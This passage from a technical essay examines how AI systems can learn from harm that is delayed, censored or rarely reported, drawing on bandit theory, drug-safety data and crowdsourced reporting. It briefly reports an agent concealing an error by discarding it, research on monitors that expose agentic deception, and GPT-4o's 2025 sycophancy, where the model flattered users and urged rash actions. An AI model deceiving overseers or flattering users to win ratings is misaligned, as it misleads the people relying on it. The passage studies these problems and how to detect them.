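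Giving the evaluation more of the record can reduce this problem. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that hand-specified belief models don't transfer to open-ended tasks. They train a second model, the *monitor*, to read the agent's whole interaction and look for deception that the ordinary evaluation would miss. A fixed *verifier* scores each of the monitor's claims, giving the monitor a reward of *c* for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly finding none, and −*c* for a wrong claim. The agent loses reward whenever the verifier confirms deception.

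If the verifier is perfect and the penalties outweigh the gains from deception, an agent and a monitor that both respond optimally end up with no deception. An imperfect verifier also works if its average error on any claim is below *c*/2 and the penalties are still strong enough. The correct scores for right and wrong claims differ by at least *c*, so errors this small can't reverse their order.

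In tests with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method beat the strongest alternatives by 26.0% at reducing deception in a role-playing task, and by 15.3% and 39.8% at completing search and shopping tasks without deception. The gains remained when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. This approach would catch the hidden CUDA error because the agent's record contains the command that discards it, but it wouldn't help on the shared drive, where nothing in the record shows that somebody needed a deleted file.

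### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

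Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared material, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare the results, those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy didn't come up explicitly in their testing, and none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured it. OpenAI chose the positive test results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

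The New York Times reported a more explicit warning in its investigation of the episode, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, the new version did well in A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic, but management approved it anyway.

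The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

The ratings missed some of the harm. A user who gets enthusiastic support for a rash decision may rate the answer before acting on it. If the decision goes badly a month later, the rating stays the same. Neither more ratings of the same kind nor a longer A/B test that measured only ratings and return visits would have revealed this harm. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with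 ChatGPT change over time.

The sycophantic behaviour was visible. Testers noticed that something was wrong, and the primary reward signal still discouraged the behaviour, but other signals outweighed it. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.7, while the ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. Adding the two signals with equal weights favours flattery, by 1.6 to 1.5. Halving the weight on the ratings favours candour, by 1.25 to 1.15. Changing the weights can correct this kind of error, but it can't recover information that none of the signals contains.

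It isn't clear from OpenAI's account how much of the problem came from users' false beliefs. Lang and colleagues' theory covers users who give a thumbs-up to bad advice because it seems good. Other users may enjoy flattery and would rate it highly even if they knew all its effects. Showing users more information would help with the first group but not necessarily the second.

After the episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and consider blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users. In August, *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that OpenAI had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

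OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal in training. In offline tests, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

These results confirm that evaluators could have measured sycophancy from the responses alone. OpenAI trained the model on a sycophancy score, so the offline improvement may partly reflect behaviour that the scoring misses. That makes the measurements on real conversations more informative, but they also count sycophantic responses and don't show what happened to the people who followed the advice.

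## Harm that is discovered late

Actions other than giving bad advice can also cause harm that appears late. For example, people may not miss a file deleted from the shared drive until the next quarterly report is due. Whether a system can learn from such a harm depends on when the harm *surfaces*, meaning when news of it reaches the system, and on whether anybody can match it to the action that caused it.

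| Situation | Can the system still learn? |
|---|---|
| Every harm surfaces within a known time | Yes, and regret grows with the same power of *n* as without the delay |
| Some harms surface only after observation ends | Only with outside knowledge of what share surfaces in time |
| Harms surface in time, but nobody knows which action caused them | Yes, if the system keeps to one action for long stretches |

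### A delay with a known limit

Suppose anyone who needs a deleted file notices within 30 rounds, and the agent hears about it. If the agent hears nothing in that time, it knows that nobody needed the file. Deleting a file therefore reveals whether anyone needed it, which makes the game easy even without checks. But the agent may have to make 30 more decisions before it learns how one turned out.

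Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, analysed partial monitoring with delays. When an adversary may choose the outcomes, their method runs several copies of an ordinary algorithm. A copy that has made a decision waits for its feedback while other copies make the next decisions. With a delay of *d* = 30 rounds, 31 copies take turns, and each one faces a problem that has no delay and is 31 times shorter. If the ordinary algorithm has regret of at most *f*(*n*), the copies together have regret of at most

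$$(d+1)\, f\!\left(\frac{n}{d+1}\right).$$

If *f*(*n*) is a constant times *n* to the power α, this equals the original bound multiplied by (*d* + 1) to the power 1 − α. The exponent of *n* stays the same. A delay of 30 rounds multiplies the bound by about 5.6 in an easy game and 3.1 in a hard one. A delay can't improve the game's class either, because a learner with prompt feedback could wait 30 rounds before using each piece of it and so imitate the delayed learner.

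When outcomes are random and independent from round to round, the delay only adds to the regret. The order of the results doesn't matter, so the learner can queue them and feed them to an ordinary algorithm as they arrive. The extra regret is at most the number of results outstanding for each action, times that action's excess loss. If *p* is 0.5 on the shared drive, each deletion loses 0.2 more than leaving the file, so the delay adds at most 30 × 0.2 = 6, however long the agent runs. The agent should still record every result at the 30-round mark, because the results that come in earlier are all harmful. Joulani and colleagues did not prove matching lower bounds for partial monitoring, so a better algorithm might add less regret.

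The answer is more complete for bandit feedback. Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, achieve regret of order √(*kn*) + √(*D* log *k*), where *k* is the number of actions and *D* is the sum of all the delays. This matches the lower bound up to constants. A refined version can leave some rounds out of *D* and count each as one unit of regret instead. Suppose 9,900 rounds have a delay of 30 and 100 have a delay of 5,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the delay term is about 890 if every round counts towards *D*, and about 645 if the algorithm leaves out the 100 slow rounds. The algorithm doesn't need to be told in advance which rounds will be slow.

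A designer often can't tell whether outcomes are random or adversarial. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) gives a single algorithm that does nearly as well as possible in both cases when the delay is fixed. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives one that matches the known lower bounds in both cases, up to logarithmic factors, even when an adversary chooses the delays.

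### How much harm comes before the first signal

These bounds measure delays in rounds, and a busy system goes through many rounds in a month. Suppose a service handles a million interactions a day, one in a thousand does harm, and each harm takes 30 days to surface. The service causes 1,000 harms a day, so it causes 30,000 before the first one surfaces.

The theory treats an additive penalty as minor because it doesn't grow with *n*, but here the penalty covers 30 million rounds. No learning algorithm can reduce it, since the algorithm has nothing to learn from during those 30 days. The designer can reduce it only by reducing the number of interactions. With 1% of the traffic, 300 harms would occur before the first signal.

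*Prudent-Banker* (2026) proves a related result for learners that should also stay close to a safe baseline. Long delays have the same effect as making decisions in large batches, and they force the learner to trade safety against finding the best action.

### Harms that surface after observation ends

Suppose 10 of 10,000 cases (0.1%) show harm within 30 days, and observation then stops. If half of all harms surface by then, the true rate is 0.1% / 0.5 = 0.2%. If only 1% do, the true rate is 0.1% / 0.01 = 10%. Statisticians call such data *censored*.

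The share of harms that surface in time works like a detector's detection rate, and if nobody knows it, the task can be hopeless for the same reason. If people discover a loss within the observation window after 5% of deletions on the shared drive, *p* could be 0.1 with half of the harms surfacing in time, or 0.5 with one in ten. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) describes the extreme case for rewards. Applied to harm, an action that always does harm produces the same data as one that never does, if the harm never surfaces.

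If the designer does know how quickly harms surface, the agent can correct for those that haven't surfaced yet. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) does this for online advertising, where the late event is a purchase. Each case counts as a fraction equal to the share of events expected to have surfaced by its age. Suppose the agent deleted 400 files long enough ago for 80% of harms to have surfaced, and 600 recently enough that only 30% have. These count as 320 + 180 = 500 cases. If 50 harms have surfaced, the estimate of *p* is 50/500 = 0.1, whereas dividing by all 1,000 deletions would give 0.05.

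The correction removes the bias, but learning is still slower. Vernade and colleagues prove that in the long run, no algorithm can learn faster than it would in a problem where every rate is multiplied by the share that surfaces in time. If only half of rare harms surface in time, the agent therefore needs about twice as many cases as it would if they all did.

They also assume that the delays follow the same pattern for every action. Manegueu and colleagues tested their method in simulations where the better of two actions had slower rewards. The method misidentified the best action, and its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. On the shared drive, an agent that assumed the same delay pattern for every deletion would underestimate the harm from deleting tax records, which people may need only once a year.

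Watching every case indefinitely doesn't always solve the problem. Manegueu and colleagues assume only that the share of events still hidden after *m* rounds is at most *m* to the power −α. With two actions, the best worst-case regret then depends on α, up to logarithmic factors:

| α | Share that may still be hidden after 10,000 rounds | Regret grows as |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1% | √*n* |
| 1/3 | about 5% | *n* to the power 2/3 |
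| 1/10 | about 40% | *n* to the power 0.9 |

So delays can produce growth rates that no finite game with prompt feedback has. The algorithm also needs to know α, or a lower bound on it. An algorithm that achieves the best rate for very slow events can't also achieve the better rate possible when events are faster.

### When harmful cases take longer to resolve

*Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) studies delays that depend on the outcome. In clinical trials, for instance, some side effects take longer than others to appear, so the early results are a biased sample.

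Their algorithm estimates each action's value twice, first assuming that all missing results are as good as possible and then that they are as bad as possible. It rejects an action only when the action's best case is worse than another's worst case, after allowing for sampling error. Suppose the agent finds out whether anybody needed a deleted file only when the file's project closes. Of 100 deleted files, 60 belong to closed projects, and people needed 9 of those. Ignoring the other 40 gives a harm rate of 15%, but the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 9% to 49%. The 30% threshold lies in that range, so the agent can't yet tell whether to keep deleting. If 95 of the files belong to closed projects and people needed 16 of those, the range is 16% to 21%, which is below the threshold, so deleting looks better.

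Missing results increase regret much less when the reason they are missing is unrelated to harm. If a random half of the results never arrive, the usual regret roughly doubles. But if whether a result goes missing can depend on the outcome, and two actions differ by 0.2 in expected loss, the guarantee requires waiting until about 95% of results are in. Lancewicki and colleagues show that some wait is unavoidable by constructing two worlds in which 40% of results are late and the prompt ones look identical. Until the late results arrive, every algorithm has an average regret of at least 0.1 per round in one of the two.

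Another simulation had three actions. Good results from the best action and bad results from the other two arrived 5,000 rounds late. A standard algorithm that ignored missing results eliminated the best action and never recovered.

### Correcting recent counts for late arrivals

Insurers and epidemiologists face the same problem when they need recent totals before all the claims or cases are in. A common solution is the *chain-ladder method*, which uses the growth of older counts to project newer ones. Suppose the agent deletes the same number of files each month, and by the end of March the following harms have surfaced:

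| Month of deletion | Harms known by the end of that month | One month later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| February | 24 | 36 | not yet known |
| March | 15 | not yet known | not yet known |

The latest totals are 40 for January, 36 for February and 15 for March, but the later months have had less time for harm to be discovered. The January and February counts together grew from 44 to 66 in their first extra month, a factor of 1.5, and January's count grew by a further factor of 4/3 in its second. Applying these factors gives estimates of 36 × 4/3 = 48 for February and 15 × 1.5 × 4/3 = 30 for March. By these estimates, harm rose in February instead of falling, and its fall in March was much smaller than in the latest totals.

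The correction is only right if the January count is complete. If another 40 harms from January have not been discovered yet, all three estimates are half of what they should be, and the table does not show the error. A designer therefore needs at least one group of past cases with follow-up as long as the longest plausible delay. A new system has no such group, so the designer has to wait or use the delay pattern from a similar system.

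Stoner and Economou (2019), in *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data*, applied more flexible methods to dengue fever counts in Rio de Janeiro. They treated each week's count as complete 26 weeks later. At week 114, they had 88 complete weeks to learn the delay pattern from and 26 incomplete ones to correct.

The share of cases reported in the week they occurred fell throughout 2011 and was lowest at the start of 2012, during a severe outbreak. Estimates that assumed a constant share would have understated the outbreak when the information was most urgent. For example, if the share falls from 20% to 10%, multiplying the first-week count by five gives only half of the true total.

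Their model lets the pattern drift and allows for extra random variation around it. With that variation, just over 95% of the observed first- and second-week shares fell within the model's 95% prediction intervals, compared with fewer than two thirds without it. They add that cases which never enter the records need a separate correction, based on outside information about how many are missing.

### How long drug risks take to surface

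Medicines can stay on the market for years before their harms are discovered and acted on. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that, among withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch was 4 years to the first reported adverse reaction and 10 years to the first withdrawal. A quarter of these drugs were first withdrawn 19 years or more after launch. Much of the delay can therefore come after the first report, while people work out what it means and decide what to do.

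The review also found shorter intervals for more recent drugs. Some of that trend must come from incomplete follow-up, since a drug launched ten years before the review could appear in it only if it was withdrawn within those ten years. The figures also leave out drugs whose risks nobody has yet discovered.

### Early indicators

Regulators sometimes act on an *early indicator*, a quantity that is available soon and should predict the later result. Under its accelerated approval programme, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer. According to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, the FDA approved 52 new cancer drugs this way from 2011 to 2020, and 36 of them later had a safety action such as a new warning. The median time to the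 first action was 2.2 years. Without a comparison group, these figures don't show that accelerated approval made the drugs riskier. But an indicator of benefit, such as tumour size, gives little information about side effects, so a designer worried about a late harm needs an early indicator of that harm.

Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, worked out when an indicator speeds up learning. In their model, each action immediately produces one of |S| visible states, and the loss arrives *d* rounds later. If the link between states and losses can change arbitrarily, the best regret with *K* actions is of order √((*K* + *d*)*n*), the same as without the indicator. If the link is stable, it is of order

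$$\sqrt{(K+\min\{|S|,\,d\})\,n}.$$

The indicator therefore helps if the link is stable and there are fewer states than rounds of delay. With three actions, two states, a delay of 30 and 10,000 rounds, the indicator reduces the order of regret from about 574 to 224, ignoring constants and logarithms.

On the shared drive, the indicator might be whether anybody searches for a file's name within a day. The agent quickly sees how often each kind of deletion leads to a search. It still has to wait for some late results to learn how often a search means harm, but it can then apply that to every kind of deletion. The link between searches and harm can weaken as the agent learns, as with the detectors described earlier, so the designer should keep comparing the indicator with late results.

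### Harms that nobody can trace to an action

Suppose the agent is comparing two deletion rules and receives only a daily count of lost files, without their names. Each day under rule A leads to 20 lost files and each day under rule B to 5, and these losses are discovered evenly over the following 30 days. If the agent alternates the rules daily, the count settles at 12.5 a day. It would also settle at 12.5 if the two rules' losses were swapped, so the agent can't learn which rule is worse, however long it keeps alternating.

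It can learn by alternating more slowly. If the agent uses one rule for 61 days, every harm that surfaces in the last 31 days comes from that rule, and the daily count is 20 for A and 5 for B. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2021), in *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback*, use blocks of at least 2*d* + 1 rounds for this reason. They randomise the length of the blocks so that an adversary can't exploit the changeovers. Their results for adversarial losses show how much it costs to lose track of which action caused what:

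| Feedback | Regret grows as | With 3 actions, a delay of 30 and 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | √(*Kn*) | 173 |
| Delayed, traceable | √((*d* + *K*)*n*) | 574 |
| Delayed, untraceable | √((*d* + 1)*Kn*) | 964 |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms. The learner must also know the maximum delay. If it doesn't, the bound that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues cite grows as *n* to the power 2/3.

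When outcomes are random, losing track of which action caused which result matters even less. Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, show that a learner that knows the expected delay can do about as well as if it could trace every result. Their algorithm also plays each action in long runs. It adds a "bridge period" between phases and discards the observations from it, so that results from one phase don't distort the next. They call assigning results to actions "hopeless" for a passive learner, one that can't choose when to switch actions.

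With long blocks, rule A might run during a busy quarter, which raises the count for reasons unrelated to the rule. A designer can avoid this by assigning the rules to different teams at random and running them at the same time. The designer then only needs to trace each harm to a team.

### Waiting, logging and updating

A calculation can help a designer decide how long to wait before widening a deployment. Suppose a trial of *N* interactions has produced no harm, and any harm would have surfaced by now. If the true rate of harm were *r*, the probability of seeing none would be about e^(−*rN*), which is 5% when *rN* is 3. The designer can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 3/*N*. If the next stage has ten times as many interactions, it should cause at most about 30 harms, whatever the value of *N*. That stage includes every interaction that happens before its own results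 arrive. With a million interactions a day and a 30-day lag, it includes 30 million, so the trial before it should have had about 3 million to keep the limit at 30 harms.

If only a share *s* of harms surfaces during the wait, the limit of 30 harms becomes 30/*s*, which is 60 if half surface and 3,000 if one in a hundred does. A larger trial can make up for a shorter wait when the designer knows *s*, but not when *s* could be close to zero. The calculation also assumes that the new users resemble those in the trial.

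Tracing a late harm requires adequate logs. For every action, the system should record the time, the model version, the case affected and the probability with which it chose that action. For every harm, it should record separately when the harm occurred and when it surfaced, because the differences between these times show the pattern of delays. It also has to keep these records for longer than the delay. Vernade and colleagues cite data from the advertising company Criteo in which 35% of purchases came within an hour of the advertisement, but about 13% came more than two weeks later. A system that deleted its logs after two weeks could not connect those later purchases to an advertisement.

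A learner with traceable feedback can keep updating while it waits, as long as it doesn't treat unresolved cases as harmless. It should also spread its choices across options. Lancewicki and colleagues show that an optimistic algorithm can spend a full delay on each bad option in turn, because it always takes the option that currently looks best. An algorithm that rotates among the options it hasn't ruled out collects results on all of them at once. With 20 options and a delay of 200 rounds, the delay adds regret of order 4,000 for the optimistic algorithm and 200 for the rotating one.

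When feedback is untraceable, updates should be at least 2*d* + 1 rounds apart. Model releases also need to account for delayed harm. If a company releases a new version every week and harms take 30 days to surface, four newer versions will be out before any harm from a given version is discovered. The designer can release less often, or keep a small share of users on each version until its follow-up is complete.

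## Reports from the people affected

Many harms, whether they surface early or late, enter a system's feedback only if somebody affected reports them. That person has to notice the harm, attribute it to the system and report it. The *reporting rate* is the probability that a harm leads to all three. Suppose half of the people who lose a needed file from the shared drive notice the loss, 40% of those suspect the agent, and 30% of those who suspect it tell the helpdesk. The reporting rate is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6%. If only one in thirty of those who notice suspects the agent, the rate drops to 0.5%.

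Now suppose the agent deletes 10,000 files and the helpdesk receives 20 reports, all of them true. The count fixes only the product of the harm rate and the reporting rate, which is 20/10,000 = 0.2%. At least two explanations fit:

| Reporting rate | Harm rate *p* | Harmful deletions | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3.3% | 333 | Delete |
| 0.5% | 40% | 4,000 | Leave |

Waiting for more reports doesn't help, because 200 reports from 100,000 deletions fit both rows equally well. An agent that learns only from reports has an average regret of at least 0.07 per round in one of these two worlds, by the same argument as for a detector with unknown error rates.

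A designer who knows the reporting rate can estimate the number of harms by dividing the number of reports by that rate. Each report then counts as about 17 harms at a rate of 6% and 200 at 0.5%. As with a detector, this makes the game easy, and knowing only a lower limit on the rate can be enough. With 20 true reports, for example, deleting is the better choice if people report more than 0.67% of harms, because *p* would be 0.3 at that rate.

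### How often people report

The best evidence on reporting rates comes from drug safety, where regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report side effects. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers looked intensively for drug reactions and counted how many had reached the official reporting system. A median of 94% went unreported, with an interquartile range of 82% to 98%. In the shared drive example, the median reporting rate of 6% implies a harm rate of 3.3%, while the rates at the ends of the interquartile range, 18% and 2%, imply harm rates of 1.1% and 10%.

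Serious reactions are reported somewhat more often, but not reliably. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions, the median unreported share was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, of which only 4% were reported to the national programme. It also cites an Australian hospital that reported 71.6% of its severe skin reactions.

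The same harm can be reported at very different rates, even after similar products. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (2020) studied VAERS, the US database of health problems reported after vaccination. VAERS captured 13% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after ordinary flu vaccine, but 76% after the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine. Closer attention to a new vaccine during a pandemic probably explains much of the difference.

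Mild harms can go almost entirely unreported. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of counting reactions to eye drops. Callers followed 246 patients on a glaucoma medicine for 60 days and recorded 94 reactions, all mild. Over five and a half years, the manufacturer sold about 195 million daily doses of the same medicine and received 75 reports. Per dose, that is about 0.006% of the rate found by telephone. For a brand of artificial tears, the figure was about 0.004%. These numbers are shaky because the samples were small, patients may not have used every dose sold, and the researchers worked for the manufacturer. Even if the true reporting rate were a hundred times higher, it would be only about 0.6%, close to the lower rate in the shared drive example.

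The reasons people fail to report affect all three steps. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies. The most common reason was ignorance, meaning that patients didn't recognise a reaction or didn't know they could report one. Others thought reporting took too much time, or believed that only safe drugs reach the market. In the three studies that found a link with education, more educated people were more likely to report. In one study of doctors that Aung and colleagues cite, 75.6% gave as a reason for not reporting that the reaction was already well known, and 66.3% that they were unsure of its cause.

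A designer therefore can't safely use a reporting rate from another product or group of users. The published rates may also be too high, because even an intensive search can miss harms.

### When reporting changes

The number of reports can also rise or fall while the harm stays the same. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 407,882 reports from 2012 to 2021. Between 2017 and 2018, the annual rate rose from 5.6 to 12.3 reports per 10,000 patients with outpatient prescriptions. Reports of serious reactions stayed at about 3 per 10,000, so nearly all of the increase came from reports of non-serious reactions, mostly sent in by consumers.

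Dubrall and colleagues think the most likely cause of the increase is a rule change that, by November 2017, required drug companies to forward all non-serious reports to the European database. Someone who saw only the total might have thought that medicines had become twice as dangerous within a year. The researchers add that the same change probably makes most older studies of under-reporting out of date. This applies to the 94% figure from 2006.

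Splitting the count by severity revealed the cause in this case because the rule affected only one category. A designer can prepare for this problem by recording every change to the reporting form, to who can use it and to how it is publicized. If the agent's designer adds a "report a missing file" button in the same week as a new deletion rule, they can't tell from the count which one caused an increase.

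### Learning from repeat reports

When several people can report the same incident, duplicate reports contain information about the reporting rate. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) use these duplicates in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* to study how residents report problems such as fallen trees to their city.

In their model, incidents of one type occur at an average rate Λ. Each incident stays open for some time, until somebody fixes it, for example. While it is open, residents report it independently of one another at an average rate λ, so an incident open for time *t* goes unreported with probability e^(−λ*t*). If *F* is the distribution of how long incidents stay open, the city hears about incidents at the rate

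$$\Lambda' = \Lambda\left[1-\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,dF(t)\right].$$

This gives their impossibility result. A count of distinct reported incidents reveals Λ′ and nothing more, and many combinations of Λ and λ produce the same Λ′. Suppose every incident stays open for ten days:

| | Few incidents, frequent reporting | Many incidents, rare reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per month | 100 | 664 |
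| Reports per open incident per day | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Share reported at least once | 63% | 9.5% |
| Distinct incidents reported | 63 | 63 |
| Repeat reports | 37 | 3 |

A city that throws away repeat reports can't tell these cases apart. One that keeps them can easily do so.

The estimator uses the first report only as proof that the incident exists. Counting it would bias the result, because every incident in the data has at least one report by definition. For incident *i*, the city starts counting at the time of the first report, *s_i*, and stops at a later time *e_i*, such as an inspection. If *M_i* more reports arrive in between, the estimate is

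$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\sum_i M_i}{\sum_i (e_i - s_i)}.$$

The average wait from an incident to its first report is then 1/λ. The stopping time may depend on the reports so far, which matters because cities often inspect sooner when many people complain. But it must not depend on future reports. If the city always stopped just before the second report, it would count no repeat reports, however often people reported.

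The method could work for the shared drive if several people use each file. Suppose people have reported 40 missing files, and 20 repeat reports arrived before the helpdesk restored them. If the time from first report to restoration adds up to 400 days across the 40 files, the estimated rate is 20/400 = 0.05 reports per file per day, so the average wait for a first report is 20 days. If people stop looking for a file after 30 days, 1 − e^(−1.5) = 78% of harmful deletions get reported, and the 40 known cases suggest about 51 in total. Only the rate can be estimated from the repeat reports, so the designer has to get the 30-day figure from another source.

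#### What the method found in New York and Chicago

Liu and colleagues applied this method to 223,416 requests about street trees that the public made to New York City's parks department between mid-2017 and mid-2020. The department identifies repeats only when it inspects a problem, so they analysed 81,638 inspected incidents. They used a regression to estimate how λ varies with the type of problem, the condition of the tree and the location. For three typical cases, the estimated average waits for a first report were:

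| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots affecting a sewer or pavement | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

The gap was wider across smaller areas. Residents of downtown Manhattan reported comparable problems about three times as fast as residents of Queens. Reporting was faster in areas that were denser, richer, whiter or had more college graduates. Raw counts did not show this pattern, since areas with faster reporting had slightly fewer reported incidents per tree.

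The Chicago analysis covered 949,352 requests about transport and water made between 2019 and 2022. People again reported urgent problems fastest, especially open fire hydrants, and reporting speed again varied widely between neighbourhoods. Some demographic patterns differed from those in New York.

The researchers could test the method on Tropical Storm Isaias because they knew when the damage happened. The storm hit New York on August 4, 2020, and the parks department received 15,266 requests that day, compared with about 200 on a usual day. When the researchers sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The method is therefore much better at comparing kinds of incident than at estimating when a particular incident happened.

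Another weakness is that most incidents had no repeat reports. The main model allows for incidents that can produce only one report, for instance because an official has marked the site as already reported, and estimates that these make up 66% of the total. Repeat reports can't show how quickly people report such incidents, so the model relies on the assumption that the rate is the same as for the rest.

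#### What repeat reports can't reach

The method needs independent witnesses. Liu and colleagues say that it doesn't easily handle private incidents, such as bed bugs in a flat, where the people who could report the problem probably talk to each other. If one person reports a missing file on behalf of a whole team, the lack of repeat reports makes the reporting rate look lower than it is. When a chatbot gives one user bad advice in a private conversation, usually only that user could report it, so there are no repeat reports to count. The method is much better suited to a bug that affects thousands of users of the same software.

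Repeat reports also can't reveal a kind of harm that nobody ever reports. Suppose the agent deletes files that belong to employees and to contractors, and contractors have no access to the helpdesk. Repeat reports could show that employees report 78% of their losses, but they would be the same whether contractors had lost no files or a thousand. Applying the employees' rate to everybody would hide the contractors' losses completely, even though the rate would appear well measured.

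### Comparing groups

A designer who can't determine the overall harm rate may still be able to show that one group suffers more than others. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a test that compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. The test assumes that the designer knows what share of the users each group makes up.

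Suppose contractors own 20% of the deleted files but send 35% of the reports. They are over-represented by a factor of 35/20 = 1.75. Either they lose needed files more often than other people, or they send more reports for each loss. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues assume a limit *b* on the second. For every harm that occurs in the group, the group sends at most *b* times as many reports as the whole population does. If the group is over-represented by at least a factor β, its *relative risk*, meaning its harm rate divided by the average harm rate, satisfies

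$$\text{relative risk} \;\geq\; \frac{\beta}{b}.$$

If contractors over-report by at most a factor of 1.25, they suffer harm at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. But the average could be 1% or 50%, so the designer still doesn't know whether the agent should delete files.

The test also can't show that a group isn't suffering more harm than average. If contractors suffer twice the average harm but send half as many reports per harm as average, their share of the reports is the same as if both rates were average. This is a serious gap, because the groups that report least may also be the ones whose losses get the least attention.

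Checking for a pattern after each new report would normally produce a false alarm eventually. One version of the test avoids this by treating each report as a bet. To test whether contractors send more than 35% of the reports, the designer could start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.325 after each report from a contractor, and multiply it by 0.825 after any other report. If contractors send exactly 35%, the average multiplier is 1, so the score doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 290 is at most 1 in 290. If the designer tests 29 groups this way and flags any group whose score reaches 290, the probability of ever wrongly flagging any of them is at most 10%. The full method adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.

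Dai and colleagues ran the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and looked for over-representation by a factor of 2. The betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk. However, the researchers chose myocarditis with hindsight, and they had to combine separate figures for age and sex to estimate how many people in each group had been vaccinated.

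Their other example concerns mortgages. In US data for 2019, some groups of applicants were refused loans unusually often even though their debts were low relative to their income. No reporting system existed, so the researchers simulated one under three assumptions about which refused applicants would complain. The table gives averages for the betting version, with 115 groups and a threshold of 1.2:

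| Who reports | Reports before the first flag | True relative risk of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants in good financial health | 638 | 1.70 |
| Everyone refused a loan | 519 | 1.65 |
| Mostly applicants in poor financial health | 403 | 1.65 |

The first flagged group was worse off on average in all three cases. A less cautious version of the test did worse when its assumption about reporting failed. With a threshold of 1.6 and reports mostly from applicants in poor financial health, the first group it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. Raising the threshold makes the test much slower. At 1.8, the betting version needed about 16,000 reports when most came from applicants in good financial health. These results show how the test behaves under different reporting patterns, but not which pattern real applicants would follow.

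### False and strategic reports

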